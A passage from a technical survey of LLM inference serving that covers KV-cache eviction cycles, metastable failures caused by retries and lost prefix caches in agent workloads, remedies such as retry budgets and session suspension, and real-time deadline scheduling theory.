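These results assume an endless queue. The paper also simulates random arrivals at an engine with room for 2,000 tokens, using 10-token prompts and 40-token answers. The equilibrium rate is 1.64 requests per step and the worst-cycle rate is 1.00. The queue stayed short with fewer than 1.00 arrivals per step, but with 1.40, which the engine could have handled at equilibrium, it completed only 1.00 per step and the queue kept growing.

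If steps take 40 milliseconds, the 100,000-token engine can complete 5.0 requests a second when they are staggered and 2.8 in the worst cycle. At 4 arrivals a second, it may keep up while it has spare memory. But once a surge fills the memory and starts that cycle, in the model the engine falls behind by about 4,400 requests an hour, even after arrivals drop back to 4 a second.

### Answers of two lengths

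Real requests differ in length, and this can break the rhythm. Suppose that a share p of requests have answers of a tokens and the rest have answers of b tokens. If prompts are so long that growth during the answer hardly matters, each finished request makes room for one new request. The number admitted in step n is then

x(n) = p × x(n − a) + (1 − p) × x(n − b),

a weighted average of two earlier numbers. Averaging smooths out differences, unless the two earlier numbers are always equal. With lengths 2 and 4 and an alternating pattern of 5, 3, 5, 3, the average is always of two fives or two threes, so the pattern survives. With lengths 2 and 3, it is of a five and a three, and the pattern fades. A pattern survives only if its period divides both lengths.

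With prompts of finite length, the amplification described above still occurs, so a pattern that would otherwise persist grows. In the paper's examples with 50-token prompts, the engine starts by admitting 25% too many requests. With answer lengths of 2 and 3, it is within 2% of equilibrium after eight steps, but with answer lengths of 2 and 4, the oscillation grows by about 2% per step. For two answer lengths and a common prompt length, the theorem shows that if prompts are long enough, the equilibrium is stable if and only if the answer lengths have no common factor greater than 1.

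The "long enough" condition is hard to meet, because the required prompt length grows with the cube of the longer answer's length. Answers of 2 and 7 tokens need prompts of at least 15 tokens. For an equal mix of 20- and 21-token answers, the paper's approximate formula gives about 1,700 tokens, and for 500 and 1,001 tokens it gives about 86 million. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for ordinary chatbot answers. Averaging still weakens the rhythm in such cases, but experiments are needed to measure how much this helps. The theory doesn't cover answers of random length. Their variation might break up the cycles, or a few very long answers might cause extra overflows.

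### Testing the two remedies

One remedy is to mix requests of different lengths on each GPU. Operators sometimes do the opposite and send similar requests to the same GPU, because this can make batching and cache reuse more efficient. The paper compares both arrangements in Vidur, a simulator with a reported error below 5%, and on real GPUs running SGLang. In each test, two GPUs first serve different answer lengths and then share all of them:

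| Test | Answer lengths on each GPU when separate | Evictions, separate | Evictions, mixed | Throughput gain from mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vidur | 20 / 21 | 919 | 53 | 18% |
| Vidur | 50 and 75 / 77 and 84 | 1,349 | 18 | 19% |
| Vidur | 100 and 200 / 125 and 250 | 3,708 | 2,449 | 6% |
| A800 GPUs | 5 and 10 / 6 and 12 | 397 | 9 | 30% |
| H20 GPUs | 256 and 2,304 / 1,275 and 1,285 | 59.5 | 0.5 | 20% |

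(For separate GPUs, the first four rows give the average of the two. The last row adds them up and averages over two runs.)

Mixing reduced evictions every time, even in the third row, where the mixed lengths still share a factor of 25. It also reduced them in the first row, where the prompts had only 512 tokens and the theorem would require about 1,700.

The throughput gains are harder to interpret. In the A800 test, prompts had 300 tokens and answers at most 12, so by the model's formula even the worst cycle would waste less than 2% of the engine's work. The engine also evicted fewer than two requests in a hundred, so wasted work can't explain a 30% gain. One possible reason for the gain is that synchronized admissions also bunch prefill into a few steps, which the model leaves out. The H20 test is closer to the theory because its answers were long, so each eviction wasted more work, but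 the experimenters also changed the order of the queue in that test.

In a further run, the model's output determined when each answer ended, and the experimenters changed only the order in which each GPU served two sets of benchmark questions. Interleaving the sets instead of serving them in blocks cut evictions from 34 to 15 and raised throughput by 27%. This is encouraging for real traffic, but it is a single run, and the two orders completed different mixtures of questions in the period measured.

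The other remedy is to admit no more than x* requests per step, even when more would fit. In the 100,000-token example, this means about one request every five steps. After at most 900 steps, all the requests admitted before the limit took effect have gone, and those admitted under it never take up more than 99,450 places. In Vidur, with answers of 100, 125, 200 and 250 tokens, a limit of five admissions per step reduced evictions from 2,232 to zero. Throughput rose by 28% and mean latency fell from 234 to 190 seconds. Mixing the same four lengths without a limit had left 2,449 evictions, so limiting admissions looks like the more reliable remedy. However, the experimenters chose five by trying every limit from one to ten.

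To set the limit, an operator has to know how long answers will be. If they average 1,000 tokens instead of 900, admitting one request every five steps requires about 120,000 places, and evictions start again. A limit in whole requests per step is also too coarse for this example, because even one per step is five times too many.

Existing engines have simpler controls. If evictions are frequent, vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* recommends running fewer requests at once or making more memory available. SGLang's *hyperparameter tuning* says an operator can raise a setting that makes the engine admit requests more cautiously, but that about one eviction a minute is acceptable.

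Limiting admissions also makes requests wait before they start. In *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) capped each copy of a model at 64 unfinished requests while it solved mathematics and programming problems. Requests waited an average of 261 seconds for their first output in mathematics and 225 seconds in programming. The wait was under 0.1 seconds with their own system, Stint, which admits requests freely and evicts some later. Once requests had started, the cap gave the slowest of them a steadier flow of tokens. They did not tune the cap, so a better one might have shortened the wait.

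### What an eviction costs

The congestion model seems to contradict the stability theorem of Nie and colleagues. For the 100,000-token example, their formula gives the same capacity of 0.20 requests per step, and the theorem guarantees stability almost up to that rate for any work-conserving scheduler, including one with greedy admission. In the congestion model, the same engine may handle only 0.11 requests per step.

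Both results are correct because the two models treat a full memory differently. Nie and colleagues assume that the engine can move a cache to main memory and back with no overhead, so the request continues where it stopped. Each full step then removes about 100,000 token-steps from the outstanding work. In the congestion model, an evicted request starts over, so the work already done on it returns to the total. Over the worst cycle, evictions add back an average of 45,000 token-steps per step, which leaves a net reduction of 55,000. Each request needs about 495,000 token-steps, so the engine completes 0.11 requests per step.

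Real engines lie somewhere between the two. vLLM currently discards the cache by default and recomputes it, which takes extra computation. But *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), the paper that introduced vLLM's memory management, points out that the engine can treat the prompt and the tokens produced so far as one new prompt. A request evicted after producing 450 tokens then needs one prefill pass to recover instead of 450 decode steps. Neither theorem covers this case, in which the request returns with 551 places to fill instead of 101.

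The original vLLM could also move caches to main memory. When it did, it stopped accepting new requests until all the evicted ones had finished. This pause would hold back the bursts of admissions that drive the cycle.

Measurements on vLLM suggest that it usually loses far less than half its throughput. When Nie and colleagues overloaded it with prompts and answers averaging 805 tokens each, it completed slightly more than their formula predicted. If every prompt and answer had been exactly that long, the worst cycle would have reduced throughput by 25%. The lengths varied widely, so there was little to synchronize, and recomputation may also have taken little time, but we can't tell from this test which explains the result.

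Shi and colleagues measured a harder case, 399 olympiad mathematics problems with a median answer length of about 17,000 tokens. vLLM, set to recompute evicted caches, made about 510 evictions per run. Stint, which saves evicted caches in main memory and gives stalled requests priority to return, had 12% higher throughput than vLLM. On two other sets of long answers, the difference was between −0.5% and +3.6%. These figures reflect both the saved work and the different scheduling, and Shi and colleagues did not separate the two effects on the olympiad problems.

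Throughput greatly understates the harm evictions did to individual users. With recomputation, 23% of the olympiad requests paused mid-answer for more than a minute, and 16% for more than five minutes. The longest pause was over 13 minutes. LMCache and HiCache, two systems that keep caches in main memory, had almost the same share of long pauses, because an evicted request still has to wait while the others grow into the space it left. With Stint, no pause exceeded 50 seconds, but pauses became far more common, and the median request's longest pause rose from 0.24 to 30 seconds. Stint also used about four times as much main memory as recomputation.

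## Failures that outlast the surge: retries and lost caches

The stability theorems assume that slow service doesn't create more work, and two common features of LLM services break that assumption. Clients resend requests that take too long, and engines rely on stored conversations that a long backlog pushes out of memory. After a surge of a few minutes, either can keep an engine slow for an hour or more at a load it handled easily before.

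Engineers call this a metastable failure. A trigger, such as a load spike, pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. "Metastable" comes from physics, where oversaturated water vapour can persist until a rare disturbance makes it condense. Nathan Bronson used the word on Facebook's engineering blog in 2014 to describe a traffic imbalance between the company's network links. He and three co-authors later set out a general framework in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), but left open how to build systems that withstand metastable failures nobody has seen before. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering and operations research.

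The following year, for *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for more cases. They found 22 at 11 organizations, and retries sustained more than half of them, according to Zhang and Wang's *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026).

### A queue that stays full

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) analyses a server that can complete 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients that get no answer within 9 seconds resend the request, up to three times. The original stays in the queue, so the server may process the same request four times. In their simulation, arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue filled to about 100 requests and was still full 600 seconds later.

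Without retries, a queue of 100 would shrink by half a request a second and empty in about 200 seconds. But a request that joins behind 100 others waits about 10 seconds, and with retries, its client has already resent it before the server reaches it. If every request goes through all four attempts, the server receives 38 a second and is always busy, but it answers almost no requests before they time out.

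To find such states without long simulations, Alvaro and colleagues reduce the system to a Markov chain whose state is the number of requests at the server and the number waiting to be retried. The most important quantity is the probability that a new request will time out, which they take to be the probability that the server completes no more requests in 9 seconds than are already there. The server completes 90 on average in that time, so the probability is about 2% with 70 requests at the server, 16% with 80 and 53% with 90.

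One can then calculate the drift for each pair of numbers. When both are small, they tend to shrink. When the server has about 65 requests or more and enough others are waiting to be retried, both tend to grow. So at the same arrival rate, the same server's queue can drift towards empty or full, depending on how many requests are already at the server and how many are waiting to be retried.

The simplest queue can't do this, because its drift is the same however many requests it holds (−0.5 a second in this example). Retries make the arrival rate depend on the length of the queue, so one system can have both kinds of drift.

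The formal definition uses escape probabilities. The escape probability from "full" to "empty" is the chance that the system, starting full, becomes empty before it is full again. Usually it completes a few requests and fills right back up, so this chance is tiny. Alvaro and colleagues call a system metastable with respect to a set of states, here "empty" and "full", if

(number of states) × (largest escape probability between states in the set) / (smallest probability of reaching the set from outside it) ≪ 1,

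where the probability in the denominator is the chance of reaching the set before returning to the starting point. In other words, the system soon ends up either empty or full, and then very rarely switches.

The eigenvalues of the matrix of transition rates also indicate how long switching takes. One eigenvalue is always zero. If there are two metastable states, exactly one other is very close to zero, and its magnitude is roughly 1 divided by the mean time to leave the less persistent state. If that magnitude is 0.0001 per second, the mean time is about 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

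A system can be stable in the long run and still be stuck for hours. Alvaro and colleagues prove that their model of a server with a limited queue is positive recurrent, so a full queue will drain eventually. But it drains only after a chance run of few arrivals or fast service, and positive recurrence puts no limit on how long that takes. In an example inspired by an industrial service, the first of two servers passes on 0.5 requests a second to the second, which can complete 2.8, a nominal load of 18%. However, the first server can have 32 requests outstanding at the second, and these take over 11 seconds to process, longer than the 5-second timeout. The calculated time for the effect of this system's starting state to fade is about 10 million seconds, or 116 days.

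The calculations also suggest remedies. The single server can complete 90 requests within the 9-second timeout, and the system becomes metastable when its queue can hold more than about 90. With a shorter queue, the server would refuse more requests during a spike but answer most of those it accepted in time. If the queue is already full, reducing arrivals to 8 a second empties it quickly in the simulation. These predictions are for simulated servers, and Alvaro and colleagues had to adjust the model to match the simulation, for example by changing its timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds.

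### Faults and failures

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in how components affect each other. It defines a metastable fault as a cycle of components that would each settle down alone, but can disturb the next one in the cycle while settling. For example, a client resends a request to get its answer, which lengthens the server's queue. As the server works through that queue, it spends time on copies of requests it has already answered, which keeps other clients waiting.

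To make this precise, they give each component a potential, a number that is zero in its good states and that its own actions never increase. The server's potential could be the number of queued requests beyond what it can process in one step. An action is destabilizing if it can raise another component's potential, or leave it unchanged when it is above zero. They prove that a metastable failure is possible only if the system contains a cycle of destabilizing actions, so checking every pair of interacting components and finding no such cycle rules out metastable failure.

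The converse doesn't hold, because a system with a fault can still recover every time if it handles work in the right order. A server could keep retries in a separate queue and serve new requests first until it has caught up. Clients could wait longer after each failed attempt, so the server has time to clear its backlog. Both remedies leave the cycle in place but keep it from sustaining itself.

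The two theories define failure differently. In the Markov model, failure is a matter of time scales, and the system always recovers eventually. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that a system has a metastable failure if even one possible run never settles after the disturbance ends, however improbable that run is. Ruling this out is a stronger guarantee, but it depends on well-chosen potentials and a complete list of interactions. They mention a server cluster in which the cycle ran through the temperature of the room, an interaction few designers would have included in a model. After the air conditioning failed, a thermal manager put a hot machine to sleep, and the load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work.

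They also object that Markov models of this kind discard too much information. A queue of 100 new requests and a queue of 100 useless copies have the same length, but serving the copies helps nobody. This criticism is fair and may partly explain why Alvaro and colleagues had to adjust their model to the simulations.

### Impatient clients at a vLLM engine

Zhang and Wang tested what retries do to a real LLM serving engine. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, in vLLM on one H100 GPU. Prompts averaged 12,000 tokens and answers averaged about 400. The engine's measured capacity was 2.78 calls a second. In each run, calls arrived at 0.6 times capacity for two minutes, 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and 0.6 times capacity again for twelve minutes. Clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, pausing for at most 3 seconds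 before each retry.

The surge leaves the engine with 1.7 × 107 ≈ 182 seconds of work at full speed. The spare 0.4 of capacity can clear this in about 455 seconds, and without retries, service returned to normal 480 to 540 seconds after the surge. With retries, a new call waits longer than 120 seconds, so it times out and its client tries again. If each call makes four attempts, calls arriving at 0.6 of capacity create a load of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times capacity, and none of the calls that arrived after the surge got an answer.

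Smaller surges did less harm in Zhang and Wang's tests. All three models recovered, despite the retries, from a surge to 1.5 times capacity, which leaves a backlog of 54 seconds of work. Two of the three recovered from a surge to twice capacity, which leaves 107 seconds. Zhang and Wang ran each combination only once, but the results suggest that the failure starts when the backlog gets close to the clients' timeout. If so, with clients that wait ten minutes, the failure would start at a backlog of about ten minutes.

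**Cancelling abandoned work.** The engine could stop working on a request when the client gives up. In the experiment, a proxy between the clients and vLLM closed the connection as soon as that happened, and in the traced runs vLLM dropped the request within half a second. This helped when clients didn't retry, and service recovered after 360 seconds. With retries, no run recovered while calls kept arriving, and only 12–38% of the calls made after the surge were ever answered.

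The traces suggest why. The queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so an attempt spent almost all its time waiting. An attempt that reached the GPU at all typically did so less than half a second before its client gave up. vLLM began to process the prompt, then dropped the request when the client left, and the retry went to the back of the queue to wait another 120 seconds.

As a result, 79–85% of the prompt tokens that the GPU computed belonged to attempts that vLLM later dropped. With the default limit of 8,192 tokens per step, about half of that wasted work was already running on the GPU when the cancellation arrived, and vLLM could not stop it. No retry could reuse what the engine had computed for the previous attempt. Limiting steps to 2,048 tokens reduced the share of wasted work that vLLM could not stop to about a quarter and raised the share of answered calls from 13–16%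 to 22–24%, but service still did not recover.

**Limiting retries.** Zhang and Wang then compared controls that keep retries from adding work. A retry budget refuses retries once they exceed 10% of first attempts over the past minute. Coalescing connects a retry to the attempt that the engine is already working on for the same call, so the client gets that answer and the engine does nothing twice. A queue cap limits how many requests can wait. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

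| Control | Did service recover? | Surge calls answered in the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| Retry budget and cancellation | Yes | 51–53% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100% |
| Coalescing, with cancellation after 10 seconds | Yes | 100% |
| vLLM refuses requests once it holds 100 | Yes | 41% |
| Proxy sends at most 100 to vLLM, newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |

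(The rows come from several sets of runs, so small differences mean little.)

The retry budget stopped retrying the surge calls and protected the later ones. Combined with cancellation, it answered within 120 seconds 99% of the calls that arrived at least two minutes after the surge. In the same set of runs, coalescing with delayed cancellation answered 89% of these calls in time and the rest late. Coalescing is therefore better for an agent that can't continue without an answer, and the budget with cancellation is better for an application that has no use for a late one.

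Coalescing a retry with the original request fails if the engine cancels that request immediately, because the retry then has nothing to connect to. In two such runs, the proxy could not connect any retries, and service did not recover. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling solved this, because clients retried within 3 seconds.

Queue caps do not always restore service. vLLM can complete about 338 requests in 120 seconds, and with a cap of 338, only one of two runs recovered under each cancellation setting. A cap of 100 worked because the requests it accepted waited much less than the timeout. But when the proxy applied the cap of 100 and held the remaining requests in its own queue, in order of arrival, service did not recover, presumably because the long wait had moved to the proxy. Service did recover when the proxy sent the newest requests first.

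Of the 137 runs, 80 recovered, and in all 80 the proxy created work for the engine more slowly than the engine could complete it. Operators should probably watch this rate more closely than the number of attempts, though one run failed to recover even with the rate at 98% of capacity. The experiments used one version of vLLM, synthetic prompts and a single retry policy, so the percentages won't carry over to other services. The queueing argument behind them should still apply wherever clients have a fixed deadline and retry soon after it.

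### Agents that lose their cache

The second feedback loop comes from lost caches and can occur without retries. An AI agent repeatedly calls the model, runs a tool such as a search or a test program, and adds the result to the conversation. Each call sends the whole conversation. Engines therefore keep the conversation's KV cache between calls, so that only the new tokens need prefill. This is called prefix caching. When memory is full, the engine discards the caches that have gone unused for longest, and the next call in each of those conversations must process everything again.

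Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, replayed 216 recorded agent sessions on SGLang, with one H100 GPU for prefill and one for decode. The median prompt had 25,600 tokens, and 98% of prompt tokens had already appeared in the previous call. New sessions arrived at 3.3 a minute, and about 42 were active at a time. They then raised the arrival rate for ten minutes, by 33% in one run and by 100% in another.

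The engine recovered from the smaller surge within twenty minutes. After the larger one it kept getting worse, although arrivals had returned to 3.3 a minute. The share of prompt tokens found in the cache fell from 0.95 to 0.27, and the median time to first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60. Of the sessions that arrived in the following hour, 17 finished acceptably, compared with 138 in the run without a surge, an 88% loss of goodput. (A session counts if it takes at most four times as long as on an idle engine and its tokens arrive at a steady pace.)

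When calls get slower, sessions last longer. By Little's law, more sessions are then active at once, and they need more cache in total. Once the active conversations totalled about twice the size of the cache, the hit rate dropped sharply. The engine then had to reprocess long prompts, which made calls even slower.

To test whether leftover sessions sustained the failure, Lu and colleagues ran a separate experiment with a ten-minute burst of short sessions at four times the usual rate. At the end of the burst, about 110 sessions were active, 65 of them from the burst. When the researchers terminated those 65, service returned to normal within two minutes. In another run they let the burst sessions finish, which took up to 25 minutes, and by then too many ordinary sessions had piled up. At minute 90, long after the last burst session had ended, there were still 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions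 as in a run without a burst. Because the two burst runs differed only in whether those 65 sessions were terminated, this is unusually direct evidence that leftover sessions sustained the failure.

**The fluid model.** Lu and colleagues describe the loop with an equation that treats the number of active sessions, N, as a continuous quantity:

dN/dt = λ − D(N),

where λ is the rate at which sessions arrive and D(N) the rate at which they finish. With few sessions, D rises with N. It peaks when the conversations outgrow the cache, then falls to a low level at which the engine recomputes almost everything.

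If λ lies between that low level and the peak, it equals D(N) at two values of N. The smaller value is the healthy state, to which the system returns after small disturbances. The larger is a tipping point. Slightly above it, fewer sessions finish than arrive, so N grows and even fewer finish. A surge that pushes N past the tipping point does lasting damage, and the closer the normal load is to the peak, the smaller the surge needed.

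Suppose an engine can finish up to 10 sessions a minute with a warm cache and 2.5 with a cold one, and 5 arrive each minute. With a warm cache, the engine is at half its capacity. If a surge makes it lose the cache, active sessions keep increasing by 2.5 a minute even after arrivals return to 5 a minute. Arrivals would have to fall below 2.5 a minute for the engine to recover. In simulations, an engine with one prefill and three decode GPUs ran at half the load it could sustain, then received a surge of four times the normal rate. It recovered when arrivals then fell to 10% of the sustainable load, but not when they fell only to 20%.

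The model also predicts that engines are vulnerable if their cache fills up before their decode memory does. Adding decode GPUs can therefore make the cache the weak point. In 36 simulated deployments, the model identified all 17 in which the cache was the first limit, but also wrongly included 8 of the other 19. It overestimates recovery because it treats the hit rate as depending only on how much cache the active sessions need. In simulation, when those sessions needed 1.6 to 1.7 times the cache's capacity, the hit rate was 0.81–0.93 in runs without a surge and 0.26–0.37 after a collapse.

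Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, independently found the same loop on vLLM, using an 8-billion-parameter model and a single AMD GPU for both phases. They ran twelve pairs of 90-minute tests. Both tests in a pair received the same sessions at the same times, at about 70% of capacity, and one also received extra sessions for five minutes. In nine pairs, only the test with the extra sessions collapsed and stayed collapsed. In two pairs both tests did, and in one pair neither did.

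With prefix caching switched off, the backlog from a similar burst shrank again. An engine without a cache has no second, slower state to get stuck in, but it can handle only about a quarter as many sessions. An engine with a cache can get stuck if it takes on more load than it can handle when the cache stops working well.

Huang and Liu also estimated when a collapsed engine can recover unaided. If every call misses the cache, a session takes about 78 seconds of the engine's time, so the engine can finish about 46 sessions an hour. In tests at reduced load, the backlog stopped growing at between 36 and 50 arrivals an hour. With a warm cache, the engine could finish about 180 sessions an hour, and 126 an hour were arriving when the bursts hit.

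### Getting an engine out again

The usual response to overload is to limit new arrivals. Huang and Liu tried this on seven collapsed runs, and only one recovered within 40 minutes. The sessions already admitted kept making calls, and every call missed the cache. Suspending some of those sessions between calls restored all seven runs within six minutes. The remaining sessions then fitted in the cache, sped up and finished, which made room for the suspended ones.

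Huang and Liu point out that this idea is old. Peter Denning showed in 1968 that a computer becomes very slow when it has too many active programs for its memory, and that suspending some until the rest fit solves the problem. Huang and Liu's controller admits sessions while the active conversations need less than 75% of the cache, and suspends some when they need more than 95%. It prevented collapse in every run where it was active from the start. Extra cache in main memory was less effective, since four of six runs with a burst still collapsed, though later.

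The remedy makes suspended sessions wait. Sessions that arrived in the 20 minutes after the controller started took a median of 11.6 minutes to finish, compared with 3.8 minutes on an engine that had never collapsed. With a larger model, the controller restored the cache, but the queue kept growing slowly because slightly more work was arriving than even a healthy engine could do. The operator then has to add capacity or turn sessions away.

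Lu and colleagues built a more elaborate controller called BASIN. It gives each session a fixed place in the order of service, holds back new sessions when the active ones would outgrow the cache, and stores additional conversations in idle memory on the decode GPUs. If too many sessions keep arriving, it rejects some.

A simpler prototype of BASIN, which ordered sessions by arrival time, ran on real hardware. In four surge scenarios on a server with four H200 GPUs, its goodput was 1.20 to 1.70 times that of Continuum, the strongest existing scheduler in the comparison, and 2.35 to 3.59 times that of SGLang with HiCache alone. Protecting the cache gained almost nothing on two H100 GPUs, where decode was the bottleneck and the prototype completed 56.7 sessions an hour against Continuum's 55.3.

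The full version also predicts how long each conversation will become and favours those it expects to be short. It has run only in simulation, where its goodput was 1.20 to 2.05 times that of the best alternative in six scenarios. The simulator was fairly accurate for most systems, with errors of 2–12% in six runs that Lu and colleagues had not used to tune it. But on a second set of sessions, it predicted 2.6 times the measured goodput for one competing policy. The hardware results are therefore more reliable evidence of what BASIN can do.

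BASIN never suspends a session it has admitted, which seems to conflict with the finding that limiting arrivals rarely helps. But it also changes the order of service, so some sessions finish while others wait. When the simulated controller started 45 minutes into a run, after the engine had collapsed, it got the engine to recover, but clearing the backlog took over an hour and a half.

### What load tests and gauges miss

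Before the surge, the SGLang engine was using a twelfth of its prefill capacity. GPU utilization, queue length and memory use, the metrics operators normally rely on, all suggested plenty of spare capacity. But these metrics don't measure the work the engine would have to do without its cache, which can be estimated from Lu and colleagues' figures. At 3.3 sessions a minute and 33 calls per session, the engine receives 1.8 calls a second. Processing a median prompt from scratch for each call would require about 46,000 tokens a second, but the GPU can process only 31,000.

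After the collapse, the gauges look like those of an engine that is merely busy. SGLang still completed 80% as many calls as without the surge, but its goodput was 88% lower. The vLLM engine with impatient clients and no cancellation was finishing work at 95–98% of its capacity, all of it for clients who had left. The queue won't clear, but an operator who sees these gauges may wait for it to.

Some counters are wrong during overload, when they matter most. vLLM counts a prompt's tokens only when the first token of the answer appears, so it never counts prompts that it drops before then. In the traced runs with retries and cancellation, the counter missed between a third and half of the prompt tokens that the GPU computed. Software that adds GPUs based on this counter would add too few. The cache hit rate and the total length of active conversations relative to the cache size are better warning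 signs for agent workloads.

Ordinary load tests hold the load steady, and a metastable system can pass them for a long time. In the paired tests by Huang and Liu, ten of the twelve runs without a burst stayed healthy for 90 minutes. The other two collapsed after 25 and 30 minutes, so they too would have passed a 20-minute test. A useful test has to include a surge, return to the normal load and then run long enough to show whether service recovers.

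Since a full test of a cloud service can take a day or more to set up, engineers can't try every combination of load, timeout and surge. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose using queueing models and simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable. They can plot how a service's state drifts under a given set of parameters in milliseconds, which makes it practical to search for the dangerous combinations first and test only those.

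Even a well-chosen test can miss a collapse, because chance plays a large part in whether one occurs. In Huang and Liu's experiments, bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions caused a collapse, while one of 17 did not. A two-minute burst at twice the normal rate made vLLM collapse in four runs out of ten. An engineer who tried that burst three times would have about a 22% chance of seeing the engine recover every time.

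## Meeting deadlines: what scheduling theory guarantees, and where overload breaks it

An engine can keep its backlog bounded, recover from every surge, and still deliver many answers too late. Engineers who build controllers for aircraft and factories have studied deadlines since the 1970s. Their classical method is to find an upper bound on how long each task can run, called its worst-case execution time, and then prove that every task would meet its deadline even if all of them ran that long.

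Take a processor with two repeating tasks, each due before its next turn. One needs at most 2 ms every 5 ms and the other at most 4 ms every 7 ms, so together they use at most 2/5 + 4/7 = 97% of the processor. Suppose the more frequent task always goes first. The other task's worst response time R, from release to completion, then satisfies

R = 4 + 2 × ⌈R/5⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, because the frequent task takes 2 ms out of every 5 ms that begin. Trying R = 4 gives 6, trying 6 gives 8, and 8 gives 8 again. The task can therefore finish 1 ms late. If the processor instead always works on whichever task is due sooner, both meet their deadlines. Engineers call this kind of calculation response-time analysis.

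### Where the upper bounds come from

On a simple processor, an engineer can compute a bound on a program's running time by finding the longest path through the program and adding up the slowest possible time for each instruction. This requires a limit on every loop and a detailed model of the hardware. Many developers instead run the program repeatedly and take the longest time they see.

*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026), a paper on using language models to coach drivers, takes the second route. It reports 300 runs of each of three Llama 3 models on a workstation and uses each model's longest run as its deadline: 186 ms for the model with 1 billion parameters, 250 ms for 8 billion and 613 ms for 70 billion. If all runs are alike and independent, the next one has a 1 in 301 chance of taking longer than the previous 300. At one call a second, that is about 12 late answers an hour. A safety margin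 would reduce the number, but the deadline would still rest on measurement rather than a proved bound.

It is harder to prove that a task will meet its deadline on a GPU, because the task consists of many small programs called kernels, and programmers can't see how the hardware orders kernels that are ready at the same time. In *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by adding artificial dependencies that force the kernels to run in groups. Within a group, they divide the GPU's processors in proportion to each kernel's work, so that all the kernels finish at about the same time. They can then bound the total time for a single task that the GPU repeats at a fixed interval. The calculation requires the longest time each kernel takes on one of the GPU's processors, which still has to be established separately.

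### Earliest deadline first

Earliest-deadline-first scheduling, which always runs the job with the nearest deadline, is optimal on one processor, meaning that it meets every deadline whenever any schedule could. The proof starts with a schedule that meets all deadlines but at some moment runs job B while job A, which is due sooner, waits. Swapping that slice of B with a later slice of A keeps both jobs on time, because A runs earlier and the moved slice of B still finishes before A's deadline, which comes before B's. Enough such swaps turn any schedule that meets all deadlines into an earliest-deadline-first schedule.

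The scheduler doesn't need to be told how long the jobs will run. But the proof assumes that the scheduler can interrupt a job at any moment with no overhead, and that no job has to wait for another to release a shared resource.

Earliest-deadline-first also fails on two processors. Suppose two jobs need 1 unit of time each and are due at 2, while a third needs 3 units and is due at 3. It starts the two short jobs first, so the long one starts at 1 and finishes at 4. Starting the long job at once and running the short ones in turn on the other processor would meet all three deadlines. Koren's doctoral thesis, *Competitive On-Line Scheduling for Overloaded Real-Time Systems* (1993), cites a proof by Dertouzos and Mok that no scheduler is optimal on two or more processors unless it knows in advance when jobs will arrive.

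Under overload, earliest-deadline-first can miss most deadlines even on one processor. Suppose four jobs of 2 units each arrive at time 0 and are due at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each finishes exactly at its deadline. If a job of 1.5 units due at 1.9 also arrives at time 0, it runs first because it has the nearest deadline, and it finishes at 1.5. The other four then finish at 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 9.5, all of them late. Dropping only the job due at 2 would have let the remaining four, including the new one, finish on time.

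If the engine abandons each job at its deadline, it wastes half a unit on the job due at 2 and then completes the remaining three on time. But abandoning late jobs doesn't always work. Suppose a 10-unit job due at 10 starts at time 0, and a 1-unit job due at 9.9 arrives at 8.9. Earliest-deadline-first switches to the new job and finishes it just in time, but the large job still needs 1.1 units of work with only 0.1 units of time left. The scheduler completes 1 unit of useful work instead of 10. If the late arrival were smaller, it would complete even less, so earliest-deadline-first guarantees no fixed fraction of the possible work.

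### At most a quarter

Baruah, Koren and colleagues (1991), in *On-line Scheduling in the Presence of Overload*, asked whether any scheduler could do better. In their model, deadlines are firm, and a job completed on time has a value equal to its running time. The scheduler has no information about a job until it arrives, but then receives its exact running time and deadline. They proved that no such scheduler can guarantee more than a quarter of the total value that a scheduler with full advance knowledge could get from the same jobs.

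In the proof, an opponent chooses the jobs while watching the scheduler. The opponent offers a series of large jobs with no time to spare, so any interruption makes a job miss its deadline. Each new large job arrives just before the previous one is due, and the scheduler has to choose between them. The opponent also sends tiny jobs back to back, again with no time to spare. Together, the tiny jobs are worth as much as the large job they compete with, but if the scheduler picks one, the opponent stops sending them and the scheduler gains almost nothing.

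Large jobs of 1, 2, 3 and 3 units are enough to rule out any guarantee above one third. The opponent stops once the scheduler has committed itself to finishing a large job:

| Large job the scheduler completes | Its earnings | Earnings with foresight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Second | 2 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Third | 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 |

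A scheduler with foresight would do the tiny jobs all along and then complete the last large job offered. (The fourth large job comes without tiny ones.) A scheduler without foresight gets a third as much, whatever it does.

To hold the scheduler to a fraction 1/c, the opponent sets the length of each new large job to c times the length of the previous one, minus the total length of all large jobs so far. If c is below 4, this formula eventually gives a length of zero or less, and the opponent can stop there. At c = 4 the lengths are 1, 3, 8, 20, 48 and so on. They keep growing, so the opponent never reaches a stopping point, and the method can't prove a limit below one quarter.

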